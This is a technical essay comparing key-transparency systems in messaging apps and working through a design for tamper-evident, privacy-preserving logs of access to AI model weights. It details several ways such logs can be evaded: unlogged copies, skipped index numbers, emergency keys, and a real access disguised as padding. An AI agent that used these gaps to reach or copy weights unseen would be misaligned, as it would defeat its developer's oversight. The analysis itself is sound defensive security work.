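Apple's version, iMessage Contact Key Verification, appeared in a test version of iOS 17.2 in October 2023, according to MacRumors' *iMessage Contact Key Verification Added in iOS 17.2 and macOS Sonoma 14.2* (2023). The Eclectic Light Company's *How you can now verify iMessage contacts* (2023) had explained it to Mac users by 15 December.

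Apple's *Advancing iMessage security* describes a map like the one in CONIKS, backed by append-only logs. The operator applies a VRF to a user's phone number or email address and uses the SHA-256 hash of the result as the index of the user's entry. CONIKS computes its private indexes in nearly the same way, but hashes the output of a simpler function.

New keys usually reach the map within minutes. To let people use them sooner, Apple's server issues a signed mutation timestamp, which is a promise to make a specific change to the map. It serves the same purpose as the temporary binding in CONIKS and resembles the promise that a certificate log returns to a certificate authority. Apple allows itself 48 hours to make each promised change, and the Messages app checks that it has done so.

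Suppose an intruder controls Apple's servers and on Monday at noon gives Alice a false key for Bob with a valid timestamp. Alice's phone accepts the key at once, and the intruder has until Wednesday at noon to put it into the map. If the key does not appear by then, the check on Alice's phone fails, and if it does, Bob's devices can find it there. Either way, the intruder may read up to two days of messages before the deadline.

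### Checks on iPhones

Bob's devices regularly look up his own account and compare the answer with the map. They also compare it with a list of his devices that they keep in encrypted storage, which Apple cannot read or change. A device that Bob never added would be in the map but missing from the list. WhatsApp's design compares the log only with the key on Bob's phone.

Most legitimate key changes come from new devices, so the design has to accept these without a warning. Each iMessage account has a signing key, which the user's devices share through Apple's encrypted keychain. A new device signs its message keys with this account key. Contacts who have compared verification codes with the user have stored a hash of the account key, so the comparison remains valid when the user adds a device. Warnings had been the biggest challenge for CONIKS, and Apple required its warnings to be rare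 and accurate.

The Messages app also checks that some of Apple's logs are append-only, a check that WhatsApp leaves to outsiders. The app does not receive every change to the map, so it presumably cannot confirm that each version follows correctly from the one before. Apple acknowledges that only third-party auditors can detect some inconsistencies. Apple does not explain whether Bob's devices also review past values, so they might miss a false key that was added to the map and removed between two of his checks.

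Messages puts log hashes inside the encrypted part of a small percentage of messages to expose split views, and the receiving phone compares them with its own. Apple doesn't give the percentage. If it were 1% and Alice sent 50 messages a day to people who see the real log, the chance of exposing a separate log would be about 40% on the first day and 97% within a week.

Alice sees an error in a conversation only if both she and Bob have turned the feature on. An intruder might try to suppress the error by telling Alice's phone that Bob never turned it on. The map therefore also records Bob's choice, and his devices check that the record is correct.

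### The public auditor that Apple planned

Apple reported more than two billion new log entries a week, whereas the largest certificate logs had received about two billion over four years. Apple said it was starting with an internal auditing service while it resolved bugs because of this scale, and that it would share details of its public auditing strategy in 2024.

Apple's post still contained only that promise in September 2026, and the company does not appear to have published the details since. Outsiders therefore cannot inspect a stream of audit proofs, as they can for WhatsApp, or the signatures of an independent auditor. An internal auditor can catch software faults and perhaps an intruder who controls only part of the system, but it does not protect users from Apple itself or from a government that can compel Apple to act.

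In that case, users depend on their own devices and on the hashes exchanged in messages. These checks do more than WhatsApp's app did in 2023, but they work only among people who have turned them on.

### Signal and the smaller systems

Signal launched automatic key verification in August 2026, built on an earlier draft of the IETF protocol. The app regularly and automatically checks its owner's entries, and checks a contact's when the user taps a button (Yen, 2026, *Introducing Automatic Key Verification*). According to Trail of Bits, the app requires recent signatures from auditors run by Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits, so a malicious server could maintain a split view for at most a week before warnings appear.

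Google has abandoned its 2017 project. Keybase, an encrypted messaging app, published its own form of key transparency from 2015, in which users' keys form chains of signed statements. Lawlor and Lewi also list a 2020 system from Zoom. Proton's directory for encrypted email followed in 2023.

### No public report of a false key

No deployed key directory appears to have publicly caught a false key. Galicer and colleagues say that WhatsApp's log and its auditor both remained uncorrupted despite their outages. The claim comes from the companies that run the two systems, and it concerns the structure of the log. If WhatsApp added a false key according to the rules, the log would remain uncorrupted and Cloudflare would sign the epoch containing that key.

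The lack of public reports is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried. On WhatsApp, Bob or Alice would detect an attack on Bob only by opening the right page at the right time. On iMessage, both would first have to turn the feature on. Any warning then goes to one person, who may blame a software fault. Key transparency could therefore expose several false keys without the public hearing about them.

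According to Schinkel, the Bochum researchers argue that the main benefit is deterrence, because a company that knows any key swap could be detected has a reason not to attempt swaps on a large scale. This argument is plausible for mass surveillance, where thousands of phones would hold the evidence. It is weaker for an attack on one person for one hour, particularly if that person's phone checks only the latest key.

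The table compares the four largest services. Its last column matters most for such an attack because only the owner's phone can recognise a false key.

| Service | Who audits | What the auditors cannot see | Delay before a new key is in the log | Checking on by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | Cloudflare since 2024; anyone can check the public proofs | phone numbers and keys | 5 minutes in 2023, later 30 seconds | only when the user opens a contact's details or encryption page |
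| Messenger | Cloudflare; anyone can repeat its checks | account identifiers and keys | about 2 minutes | available in one-to-one chats; Meta describes no background checks |
| iMessage | Apple's internal service | a VRF masks the identifiers; no outside auditor receives data | usually minutes, at most 48 hours | no, users have to turn it on |
| Signal | Signal, Cloudflare and Trail of Bits | phone numbers, usernames and keys | no fixed interval; auditors' signatures may be up to 7 days old | yes for the user's own entries; a contact's need a tap |

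## Whether the key-directory design fits records of access to model weights

Key transparency protects Bob because his phone can check which keys are his, and because an operator must put a false key in the log to get Alice to accept it. An AI developer could store its weight-access records in the same kind of tree and have outside witnesses countersign the roots. But there is no obvious counterpart to Bob who could recognize a false record, and a thief could copy the weights without creating a log entry.

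### What developers restrict and record

Developers commonly promise in their safety policies to protect model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this protection among the shared elements of twelve published policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also describe how people get access to weights.

In May 2025, Anthropic described the controls it had added under ASL-3, a security standard for its more capable models. An employee who needs the weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also collects security events in a central log, which software analyses for suspicious activity, and requires partners that run its models to keep their own audit logs.

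OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval and "detailed logging" among the protections for unreleased weights. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it had cut back standing privileges (access that people hold permanently) and was improving how it collects and monitors security logs. In a security statement for its partnerships with governments, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval.

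Anthropic plans to record much more. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, sets a goal of "comprehensive, centralized records" of all its critical AI development by 1 January 2027. AI systems would search these records for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, both human and AI.

The roadmap and the security sections of the two companies' reports mention no outside witness for these records and no published root or commitment that an outsider could later check the records against. A developer might have such an arrangement without announcing it.

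Both companies hold ISO 27001 certificates and undergo SOC 2 Type II audits, which test whether a company's controls work over a period of months. But the outside auditors rely heavily on records that the company gives them. If the company can rewrite those records, it can show the auditors an edited version.

The 2025 standard also left out the insiders for whom an access log would matter most. It covered employees without access to the systems that process weights, but Anthropic considered the risk from employees who had such access, or could request it for a limited time, out of scope.

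### Earlier designs for secret records

Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem in courts and data sharing, where the public wants to know that officials follow the rules but cannot read the files. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to show that recorded actions are consistent with secret judicial decisions.

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, applied the idea to US electronic surveillance. Google received 27,850 requests for data from US law enforcement agencies in 2016. Court orders lie behind many such requests, and judges often seal the orders so that suspects don't find out. The seals are supposed to be temporary, but courts forget to lift them. In the proposed system, everyone involved posts to a public append-only ledger:

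1. The judge posts a commitment to the order, along with the date when the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its data request, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order.
3. The company posts a commitment to its response, with a proof that it handed over only what the order and the request covered.

When the seal expires, the public can demand that the judge open the commitment. Until then, the proofs show that each step followed from an earlier one. If linking a request to a particular order would reveal too much, the agency can instead prove that the request matches one order in a group, such as all orders from the last month.

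*Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2018) describes VAMS, a system for people whose phone or medical records others may consult. Each request for someone's data goes into an append-only log, encrypted so that only that person and an official auditor can read it. The person can search the log for requests about them. The auditor checks the requests for misuse and publishes statistics that anyone can verify. The paper presents two prototypes, one built on a blockchain and one on Trillian, an open-source generalisation of Certificate Transparency.

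In both designs, the organisation that asks for the data is separate from the one that holds it, and each can notice if the other misbehaves. An AI developer trains and stores the weights, approves access to them and uses them, so it would have to add this separation.

### Four premises

The argument for using the key-directory design rests on four premises:

1. The developer can hide the entries from the witnesses.
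2. Someone outside the developer's control can recognise a false entry.
3. The log holds what actually happened.
4. People ask the same kind of question of an access log as of a key directory.

An access log can hide its entries the same way a key directory does. The design's other premises hold only partly for an access log, which needs different mechanisms where they fail.

### Hiding the entries

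Suppose Nina, an engineer, reads copy 7 of a model's weights at 14:02 to fix a fault, and Omar approves her request. The developer writes a record of this access and logs only a commitment to it:

commitment = HMAC(Kc, opening ‖ record)

The random opening is essential because such records are easy to guess. With 3,000 employees, 40 copies, 3 possible actions and timestamps to the second, there are about 31 billion possible records per day. If the log held plain hashes of these fields, a graphics card at the speed assumed earlier could try them all in about three seconds. A free-text reason would make guessing harder, though many reasons are probably routine. A 16-byte random opening makes guessing impractical.

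Commitments have already solved the same problem for certificate logs. Some companies don't want to publish the names of their internal servers, so Eskandarian and colleagues designed a way to log certificates without revealing those names. It uses only commitments and adds very little overhead.

Frankle and colleagues suggest Pedersen commitments for especially sensitive records, because these hide their contents even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. But they are binding only as long as discrete logarithms are hard to compute, so a developer with a large quantum computer could open an old commitment to a different record. HMAC commitments avoid this problem, so they suit records that may later serve as evidence against the developer.

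Witnesses can still see how many entries arrive and when. Frankle and colleagues note that in an area with little crime, criminals might change their behaviour just because they learn that a particular judge has approved surveillance. A burst of weight accesses could similarly reveal that a model launch is near, unless the developer adds padding entries.

### Who would notice a false entry

A witness cannot tell whether Nina really read copy 7, but the developer could show her every access filed under her name, as Bob's phone shows him his keys. She would then notice any access she did not make, whether an intruder had used her account or the developer had recorded someone else's access as hers.

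VAMS is the closest of these designs to such a check, but its users have a different interest in the result. A patient who finds that a stranger read their medical file has reason to complain. Nina is the one accessing the weights, so if she steals them, she won't report it even if the log correctly records her access.

The check also depends on Nina being able to act independently. Unlike Bob, she works for the company whose log she would check, and it may also manage the laptop she would use. Anthropic, for example, uses managed laptops. She would need software that the developer doesn't control and a safe way to report a false entry to someone outside the company.

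Bob's phone stores his keys automatically, but Nina would have to remember what she did. A security key that kept a list of the requests it had signed would help, because her software could compare that list with the log.

Servers load weights automatically whenever they start, so many accesses would be logged under the name of an automated service, with no owner to notice a mistake. In a messaging directory, an entry for a nonexistent person does no harm because nobody looks it up, but in an access log, the developer could file a real access under an invented employee's name. No owner would check that entry, and an outsider would need a reliable staff list to find it.

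The second approver, Omar, can check entries too. If the log showed him every access that he supposedly approved, he could spot a forged approval. Frankle and colleagues cite a case of forgery from the field they studied, in which a Brooklyn prosecutor, arrested in 2016, had forged judges' signatures to keep an illegal wiretap running for about a year. A judge who regularly reviewed the orders issued in their name might have caught this much sooner. Omar would not accidentally miss a forged approval in such a list, but he and Nina could agree to keep quiet about an improper access.

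A cloud company that stores the weights comes closest to Bob. It has its own records of which files the developer's accounts read and how much data left its network, and the developer cannot alter them. It could compare these records with the entries the developer opens for it. But it would be checking a large customer, and it would learn a lot about how that customer works. Developers also don't rely entirely on cloud companies. Anthropic's October update added security goals for its own data centres, which it is now building, and there may be no second set of records for those outside the company.

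Outside evaluators could fill part of this gap. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get, and plans to publish a policy proposal on this by 15 December 2026. An evaluator could ask Nina about an entry or compare it with her work schedule, but would still depend on the developer for access to both.

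A 2026 incident suggests how long improper access can go unrecognised. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models, then used models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview. The route stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider tipped off Anthropic, which contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors did not obtain any weights, but a log of their requests would have helped only if someone had read it and realised that the contractors should not have been making them.

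### Accesses that never reach the log

In a key directory, if Alice's phone requires an inclusion proof for Bob's key, the operator has to log a false key before it can deceive her. But copied model weights work whether or not the access was logged. Witnesses would not detect a missing entry, because they check only that the log is append-only.

A regulator who could read every entry in a public log would still not find an access that was never logged, so the problem doesn't come from hiding the entries. Frankle and colleagues note more generally that technology alone cannot make logged events match real ones.

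Frankle and colleagues' system relies on each party to notice the other's omissions. If the law enforcement agency doesn't log a request, the company that received it can tell the judge. If the company doesn't log its response, the agency can report that. If the two collude, they can leave everything out of the log, and the system relies on judges to ask for the log entries when the data is used as evidence in court. Hicks and colleagues assume that the requester and the data holder do not collude. Stolen weights may never come before a judge, and within one developer, the requester and the holder report to the same management.

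### What a receipt can prove

If the access system gives Nina a signed receipt for each access, she can at least show that an entry is missing. Eskandarian and colleagues described how a browser can do the same when it holds a receipt for a certificate that the log has left out.

Suppose Nina's receipt is stamped 14:02:07, and two neighbouring entries in the log are stamped 14:02:03 and 14:02:11. If the log keeps its entries in strict time order, her entry should be between them, so it is missing. Sending the receipt and the two entries to a regulator would reveal which access she was reporting. Her software can instead prove in zero knowledge that she holds a valid receipt whose time falls between two neighbouring entries.

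The regulator learns only that the log omitted something. The proof also hides the neighbouring entries, because their times would show roughly when Nina's access took place. The proof is about 330 KB and takes about five seconds to generate and three to check. The log has to sign a few extra values for each entry, and outside monitors have to check that the entries stay in order. These monitors would need to see the times, so the scheme does not fit a log that hides the times from outsiders.

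But the developer knows which receipts it has issued. If only one is missing from the log, the developer can work out that Nina probably complained. An intruder who reaches the files without using the access system never receives a receipt, so there is no receipt to prove that the log omits the intruder's access.

### Releasing a key only against a logged request

A different design, transparent decryption, makes access depend on the log, as Alice's acceptance of a key does. Nobody can decrypt the data until the log contains a request to do so. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes a minimal version in which several trustees each hold a share of the decryption key. The trustees are simple automatic programs, which charities or foundations might run on secure hardware.

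For weights, the developer could encrypt the large files with an ordinary key and then encrypt that key so that only the trustees can recover it. Suppose there are five trustees, and any three of them are enough. To load copy 7:

1. The server files a request, R, in the log, which now has the root h′.
2. It sends each trustee the request, the new root, an inclusion proof for R and a consistency proof.
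3. The trustee checks that R is under h′ and that h′ extends h, the last root it saw. If both checks pass, it does its part of the decryption and stores h′ in place of h.
4. The server combines the results from three trustees to recover the key, then decrypts the weights.

The trustees therefore also act as witnesses, but they withhold a key instead of a signature. An outsider can ask a trustee to sign its stored root together with a random number that the outsider chooses, which shows that the signature is fresh. The outsider can then compare this root with the one the developer shows. As with a group of witnesses, any two sets of three trustees share at least one member, so the developer could keep two logs only if a trustee in both sets was dishonest.

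Cheval and colleagues used ProVerif, an automatic proof tool, to verify that if an honest person encrypts a secret and anyone else later learns it, the person will find a request to decrypt it in the log, provided they can read and check the log. If they cannot, they should assume that someone has decrypted it. The proof also assumes that the trustees follow the rules, because enough dishonest trustees could decrypt the secret without a logged request.

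The condition about the honest person is a problem for weights. A patient can encrypt a file before anyone who might misuse it sees it in readable form, but a developer's own computers produce the weights during training, so the developer could keep an unencrypted copy that no trustee knows about. Transparent decryption could therefore restrain staff, intruders and AI agents who reach only the encrypted files, but it would do little to restrain the company's leadership.

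Closing this gap would require hardware that protects the weights from the start of training. One possible basis is confidential computing, which uses processors that keep data encrypted in memory and can prove to others which program they are running. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists a study of whether to use confidential computing throughout a model's development among the candidate projects for February 2026. In April, the company started two other projects instead.

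Even with honest use, the log would record only when a server obtained the key, not every access to the weights. A server that loads copy 7 on Monday may keep it in memory for weeks, so someone who takes control of that server on Friday can copy the weights without requesting the key again. Frequent restarts would shorten this period, and each would add an entry to the log.

The trustees also need to know which file a request concerns. Otherwise, someone could log a request for an obsolete model and use it to get the key for the newest one. If the log holds only commitments, the server has to open that part of the entry to the trustees or prove in zero knowledge that it matches. Opening it is simpler, but the trustees then learn which copy someone is loading and when. Cheval and colleagues mention that an extended version could keep the trustees from learning anything about the request or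 its result.

Finally, the model cannot start unless three trustees are available. A company whose customers depend on the model would want an emergency key, and its holder could bypass the log. Such exceptions are common enough that Anthropic's 2025 report lists "reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its next steps in security.

### Measuring what leaves the building

A developer can also check for missing entries by measuring outbound network traffic, because weights are large files and copying them out produces a lot of it. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights, and aims to make the limits low enough that it would probably detect a theft before it finished. At an assumed limit of 100 megabits a second, copying out a two-terabyte model would take about 44 hours.

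If an outside party ran the equipment that counts outgoing data, it could compare its counts with the log. Forty hours of heavy traffic without a matching entry would need an explanation. The comparison would not reveal someone who only used the weights inside the building, or who carried them out on a disk.

Anthropic has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights. As part of this work, it began signing all of its internal token traffic, the text fragments going into and out of its models. The signatures have revealed one rare, harmless fault. They could help detect tampering with a model, though they would not expose a stolen copy running elsewhere.

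### When a plain log is enough

In a key directory, Alice looks up Bob's key, and there must be one current answer. An investigator would use an access log to find out who accessed a particular copy of the weights and whether someone approved each access. Dozens of entries may match, and the investigator needs to know that none are missing. A plain log, which stores commitments in order of arrival, is enough for some questions, but others are easier to answer with a prefix tree that files each entry under the copy or person it concerns.

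| Question | Plain log | Prefix tree with masked labels |
|---|---|---|
| Was this record in the log on 1 March? | one inclusion proof | one inclusion proof |
| Has the developer removed or altered entries? | a witness checks a consistency proof | an auditor checks every batch |
| Does this access carry Omar's approval? | open the entry and check his signature | the same |
| Which other logged accesses concern copy 7? | open every entry | open the entries for copy 7 and prove that there is no next one |
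| Did Nina access any copy in March? | open every entry | open Nina's entries and prove that there is no next one |

Opening every entry takes little storage or computation. If a developer logs 1,000 accesses a day in records of about 300 bytes, a year's records and openings take about 115 MB, and a laptop can recompute every hash in seconds. A witness following the log needs at most about 20 hashes for each consistency proof. An inspector who is allowed to read everything can therefore find all the logged accesses to copy 7 by reading the whole plain log and picking out the relevant entries.

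The inspector could also ask for proof of approval without reading any entries. Following Frankle and colleagues, the developer could prove in zero knowledge that each access matches one of last month's approvals. This would work with a plain log, but it would prove only that an approval exists, not whether the reason was genuine or whether someone had stolen the approver's key.

Published totals can also be checked. In VAMS, an auditor who wants to publish statistics that combine several fields splits each record into an odd number of shares, such as three. Each yes-or-no field has its correct value in two of the shares and the opposite value in the third. If T of N accesses had a second approver, there are 2T + (N − T) = N + T shares marked "approved". With 1,000 accesses and 1,990 such shares, 990 accesses had approval and 10 did not. Anyone can do this calculation, but no one can tell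 from a single share whether a particular access was approved. People who know the identifiers of their own records can confirm that the auditor has included the right shares.

### When an index earns its cost

A prefix tree is useful when the person asking is allowed to see only some of the entries. Nina should be able to list the accesses under her name without seeing her colleagues' records. A government that hosts one copy of a model may have a right to know who accessed that copy but not the others.

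The developer would number the accesses to each copy and file them under the labels "copy 7|1", "copy 7|2" and so on, masked with a VRF. If copy 7 has 41 logged accesses, the developer can show the complete list by opening those 41 entries and proving that "copy 7|42" is absent. It can also prove that it logged no access to copy 7 in a particular week, by showing that entry 41 was present at the start of the week and entry 42 was absent at the end. The VRF gives each label only one valid position, so the developer cannot have hidden entry 42 elsewhere in the log.

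These proofs hold only if the developer never skips a number. It could file an access as "copy 7|45", and an inspector who stops at 42 would miss it. A hidden key in a key directory is harmless as long as Alice's phone won't accept it, but a thief can use stolen weights even if nobody finds the log entry. VAMS has the same weakness, since users try one number after another until they find no request. The trustees in a transparent decryption system could prevent skipping by refusing to release a key unless the previous number is already in the log.

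VAMS shows that an index can do without a VRF. It computes the position of a request from two private identifiers, one used by the requester and one by the data holder:

position = Enc(requester's identifier, data holder's identifier ‖ n)

Enc is ordinary encryption with the requester's identifier as the key, and n goes up with each request. The person concerned knows both identifiers, so they can find their entries without contacting either organisation. Hicks and colleagues recommend a deliberately slow hash in case the identifiers are short. Inside a company, an attacker may already know every employee's identifier, and the earlier figures suggest that a slow hash would protect 3,000 of them for only a few minutes. A VRF is better because nobody can test guesses without the developer's secret key or proofs made with it.

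The prefix tree has two drawbacks that a plain log avoids. As in a key directory, an auditor must check every batch of changes, and a stolen VRF key would expose the staff named in old entries. A plain log has no such key if every opening is random.

Each access also needs several entries. The developer has to file Nina's reading of copy 7 under both her name and the copy, and the witnesses can't tell whether it did. If the developer files the access only under copy 7, the list under Nina's name will look complete without it. With a plain log, the developer can't mislead an inspector this way, because every entry includes both the person and the copy.

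Trillian's log-backed map records every change in order in a plain log, and anyone who replays the log can rebuild the map and check its root. Staff or host governments can use the map for narrow questions, while an inspector with the right to open everything works directly from the log.

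## A weight-access log with hidden entries, worked through

This illustrative design combines parts from the earlier sections, and no developer appears to run anything like it. The example uses an invented developer with 3,000 employees, 40 copies of its models' weights and 12 people who may approve access to them. Its staff and servers access the weights 200 times on an ordinary day. Every hour, the developer adds exactly 50 entries to one plain log and has outside witnesses countersign the new root.

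### One record, one entry

When Nina reads copy 7 with Omar's approval, the developer writes a record with eight fields.

| Field | Nina's record | What it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | access | how many entries are real |
| Person or service | Nina | staff |
| Action | read | working patterns |
| Copy of the weights | copy 7 | infrastructure |
| Machine and site | machine 212, site C | infrastructure |
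| Time | 14:02:07 | working patterns |
| Approval | Omar, 13:55 | staff |
| Reason | repair a fault | possibly all of these |

The developer commits to each field separately, using the HMAC construction of McMillion and Linker with a new 16-byte opening each time, and then hashes the eight commitments together:

- field commitment: C₁ = HMAC(Kc, opening₁ ‖ 1 ‖ field₁), and likewise up to C₈
- record commitment: C = H(C₁ ‖ C₂ ‖ … ‖ C₈)

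The developer can then reveal the site without revealing the name. It sends the site field, its opening and the other seven commitments, and the recipient recomputes C. The field number inside each commitment stops the developer from presenting Omar as the reader and Nina as the approver.

Each entry also has two masked labels. If this is the 42nd access to copy 7 and Nina's 17th access to any copy, the entry is

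VRF(copy 7|42) ‖ VRF(Nina|17) ‖ C

A year of 438,000 entries, at 96 bytes each, takes about 42 MB. Someone entitled to search the log can download all of it and check that the masked label for "copy 7|43" is absent, so the log doesn't need a prefix tree or an auditor to check the tree. One entry also belongs to both the list for copy 7 and the list for Nina, and anyone who opens it can check both labels against the record.

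On an ordinary day, the other 1,000 entries are padding. Each padding entry contains the masked labels of two invented names and a commitment to a record whose type is "padding" and whose other fields are blank. The log gets 1,200 entries a day, however many accesses there were.

Witnesses receive only the hourly root, its entry count and a consistency proof. If nobody else looked at the log, the developer could avoid padding by logging a single hash each hour of all that hour's records. The padding hides the access pattern from those who receive the entries: staff, governments that host a copy, and a vetted auditor (an outside body whose staff the developer and the regulator both trust to read some of the records).

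### Names on a short list

An intruder who steals the VRF key and has the list of entries can find out who handles the weights. The intruder masks "name|1" for each of the 3,000 employees and, after each match, tries the next number ("name|2", "name|3" and so on). A year's log has about 73,000 real accesses, so this takes about 76,000 guesses, or four seconds on one core at the speed assumed earlier. The intruder then knows how often and in which hours each person accessed the weights, and can use this to choose whom to bribe, threaten or phish.

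The developer can prevent this by using random staff identifiers instead of names. A key directory can't do this, because Alice knows only Bob's phone number. Nobody has to find Nina in an access log from her name alone, so her identifier can be 16 random bytes stored by her own software. The thief would then need the table of identifiers as well as the VRF key. However, the developer could give Nina two identifiers and show her only one, so the vetted auditor would have to check that each employee has exactly one.

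The 12 approvers need more protection, because an attacker who controls one of them can approve a theft. Masking "Omar" with the VRF would not be enough, because the output would be the same in every record he approved and anyone checking it would have to know his name. *Speranza* raises both objections to VRF pseudonyms and uses identity co-commitments instead.

### Proving that an approver is authorised

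*Speranza* lets users of open-source software check that a package comes from its authorised maintainer without making the maintainer's email address public, which many maintainers don't want. The package repository publishes a commitment to the maintainer's identity. When the maintainer signs a new release, a certificate authority checks who they are and issues a certificate containing a second commitment to that identity. The maintainer then proves that both commitments are to the same identity, without opening either.

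In the weight-access log, the developer would give the vetted auditor a list of 12 commitments, one for each approver. Omar's approval would contain a new commitment to his identity and a proof that this commitment matches one on the list.

The commitments are of the Pedersen type, c = g^x · h^r, where x is the identity written as a number, r is the random opening, and g and h are public elements of a group. In the small group used earlier (powers of 2 modulo 23), let g = 2, h = 3 and Omar's identity be 5. With the opening 4, the commitment on the list is 2^5 · 3^4 = 16. With the opening 6, the commitment in his approval is 2^5 · 3^6 = 6. Dividing one by the other cancels the identity:

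16 / 6 = 18 = 3^(4 − 6) = 3^9

Omar only has to prove that he knows the exponent 9, the difference between the two openings. A simplified version of the proof resembles the one for the VRF:

1. He picks a random number, such as 5, and computes U = 3^5 = 13.
2. He hashes the commitments and U to get a challenge, say 3.
3. He sends U and s = 5 + 3 · 9 = 32, which is 10 modulo 11.
4. The auditor checks that 3^10 equals 13 · 18^3. Both are 8.

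If the approval contained another person's identity, the division would leave a power of g, and the prover could not write the result as a known power of h. The proof therefore depends on nobody knowing how g and h are related. In the small group anyone can see that 3 = 2^8. In a real group, a party that knew the relation could open any commitment as any identity. *Speranza* assumes a trusted setup for this reason. The developer is the suspect here, so it should not choose g and h alone. It could derive h by hashing an agreed public phrase, and anyone could repeat the hash to check it.

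Co-commitments add negligible computing time. On a desktop computer, creating one took 307 microseconds and checking it took 362. Even if all 1,200 entries needed one, the developer would spend 0.4 seconds a day creating them.

The method still reveals which item on the list matched. In the software case, users can see that the same person signed several releases of one package, though they cannot link that person to other packages. All of the developer's approvals would use one list, so an outsider who knew that Omar approved Nina's request could identify all his other approvals. The developer could limit this by issuing a new list every day, with fresh commitments in a new order.

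*Speranza* gives the example of a policy that requires signatures from any two of three maintainers, where the checker confirms that two different commitments matched. Because the list is opaque, the checker could not tell if the developer had entered Omar twice, and Omar could then meet a two-person rule alone. The vetted auditor therefore has to open the list whenever the people on it change.

Hiding names also makes it harder for people to find certificates issued in their name without their knowledge. Sigstore, the signing system that *Speranza* builds on, logs certificates with readable email addresses that people can search for. If the log holds commitments instead of names, a dishonest certificate authority can issue such certificates unnoticed. An AI developer would probably run its own login system, certificate authority and list of approvers, so it could forge an approval from Omar,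 and only his own check of the log would expose it.

### Signatures that only one party can trace

Boneh and Komlo, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, describe a signature that requires a minimum number of group members to sign. Outsiders can check that enough members signed but cannot learn who they were or how many were needed. The holder of a secret tracing key can identify the signers, and signers cannot shift the blame to other members of the group.

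This suits two-person approval well. The vetted auditor could hold the tracing key and use it only after an incident, while everyone else would learn only that the approval was valid. With 12 possible signers and 32 bytes per element, one version of the signature takes about 1.4 kB. In the basic scheme, a single party generates everyone's keys. If that party were the developer, it could sign as any approver. Boneh and Komlo say the group can generate the keys jointly instead.

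The auditor could also abuse the tracing key. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2024) criticises the original scheme for assuming that whoever holds the tracing key is honest and for leaving no record of the key's use. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* adds hidden witnesses to the tracing. One version combines five people's signatures in 137 milliseconds, so 1,200 entries a day would take under three minutes.

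### Machines, copies and sites

Commitments hide machine names and sites until someone opens a record. If the identifiers run in sequence, even a few openings can reveal roughly how many machines or copies exist. Suppose an outsider sees four records, for copies 7, 19, 31 and 34. A standard estimate of the total is the largest number plus the average gap, 34 + 34/4 − 1 = 41.5, and the true number is 40. Random identifiers avoid this, as long as the developer doesn't reuse its internal machine names, which often contain the location.

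If each data centre kept its own log, as would be natural, every witness would also know how many data centres hold weights. A sixth log appearing in March would reveal a new site, and a log that stopped would suggest that a site had closed or broken down. A carelessly chosen log name could give away a site's location.

A single log for all sites hides how many there are. The sites have to send their records to one program, which becomes an attractive target and a point of failure. If a site loses its connection, it must either stop all access to the weights or hold its records until the connection returns.

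The developer could instead run 16 logs from the start, more than it expects to need, and fill the idle ones with padding. That would take 19,200 entries a day, or about 0.7 GB a year. On an ordinary day, only about 1% of the entries would be real, so a random check of 30 would usually find no real record.

### An hour with 180 accesses

Batches of 50 can hold the 20 or so accesses of a normal working hour. Suppose a fault at 13:20 makes 160 servers restart and load the weights again. With the usual 20, that makes 180 accesses between 13:00 and 14:00. The next table assumes the developer logs them in order of arrival.

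| Batch | New real accesses | Real entries added | Padding added | Real accesses still waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | 180 | 50 | 0 | 130 |
| 15:00 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 16:00 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| 17:00 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 40 |
| 18:00 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 19:00 | 5 | 15 | 35 | 0 |

The last of the 180 accesses enters the log at 17:00, three hours late, and the queue empties at 19:00. Without padding, readers of the log would see 180 accesses in one hour and learn that the developer had a fault and that about 160 servers were running its models.

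A delay in a key directory makes Bob's contacts wait for his new key, but a delay in an access log gives the developer time to change or drop the record of an access that has already happened. The developer can close this gap by signing a hash of the whole queue of waiting records together with each root. The hash signed at 14:00 fixes the records waiting at that time, although their entries are added to the log later. The hash has to include a random value so that an empty queue looks like any other.

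### The weeks before a release

The pattern over weeks can reveal more than a single hour can. The table gives invented but plausible figures for a developer preparing a new model.

| Real accesses | Ordinary period | Three weeks before release | Release week |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a weekday | 200 | 450 | 900 |
| Of which between 20:00 and 8:00 | 10 | 90 | 250 |
| On a Sunday | 15 | 120 | 400 |
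| Entries per day in a padded log | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Without padding, anyone who received the entries could see the rise, the night shifts and the Sunday work. An observer who had watched one release could probably predict the next about three weeks ahead. That would be useful to competitors, investors and a thief who wanted the newest weights.

With padding, every day's batches look the same. The queue stays short even in release week, because the 650 daytime accesses come to about 54 an hour, just above the log's capacity of 50, and leave roughly 50 records waiting by eight in the evening. A large burst in a single hour would cause a longer queue. If the developer regularly exceeded 1,200 accesses a day, the queue would never empty. The developer would then have to enlarge the batches, and everyone who received them would see the change.

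### A real access marked as fake

Padding also gives the developer a way to hide an access. Suppose an executive copies the weights for a purpose the company has forbidden, and the company logs the access with the type "padding" and blank fields. The entry looks like all the others. If an inspector later demands that the developer open it, the opening is valid and shows a padding entry, and nothing in the log contradicts it.

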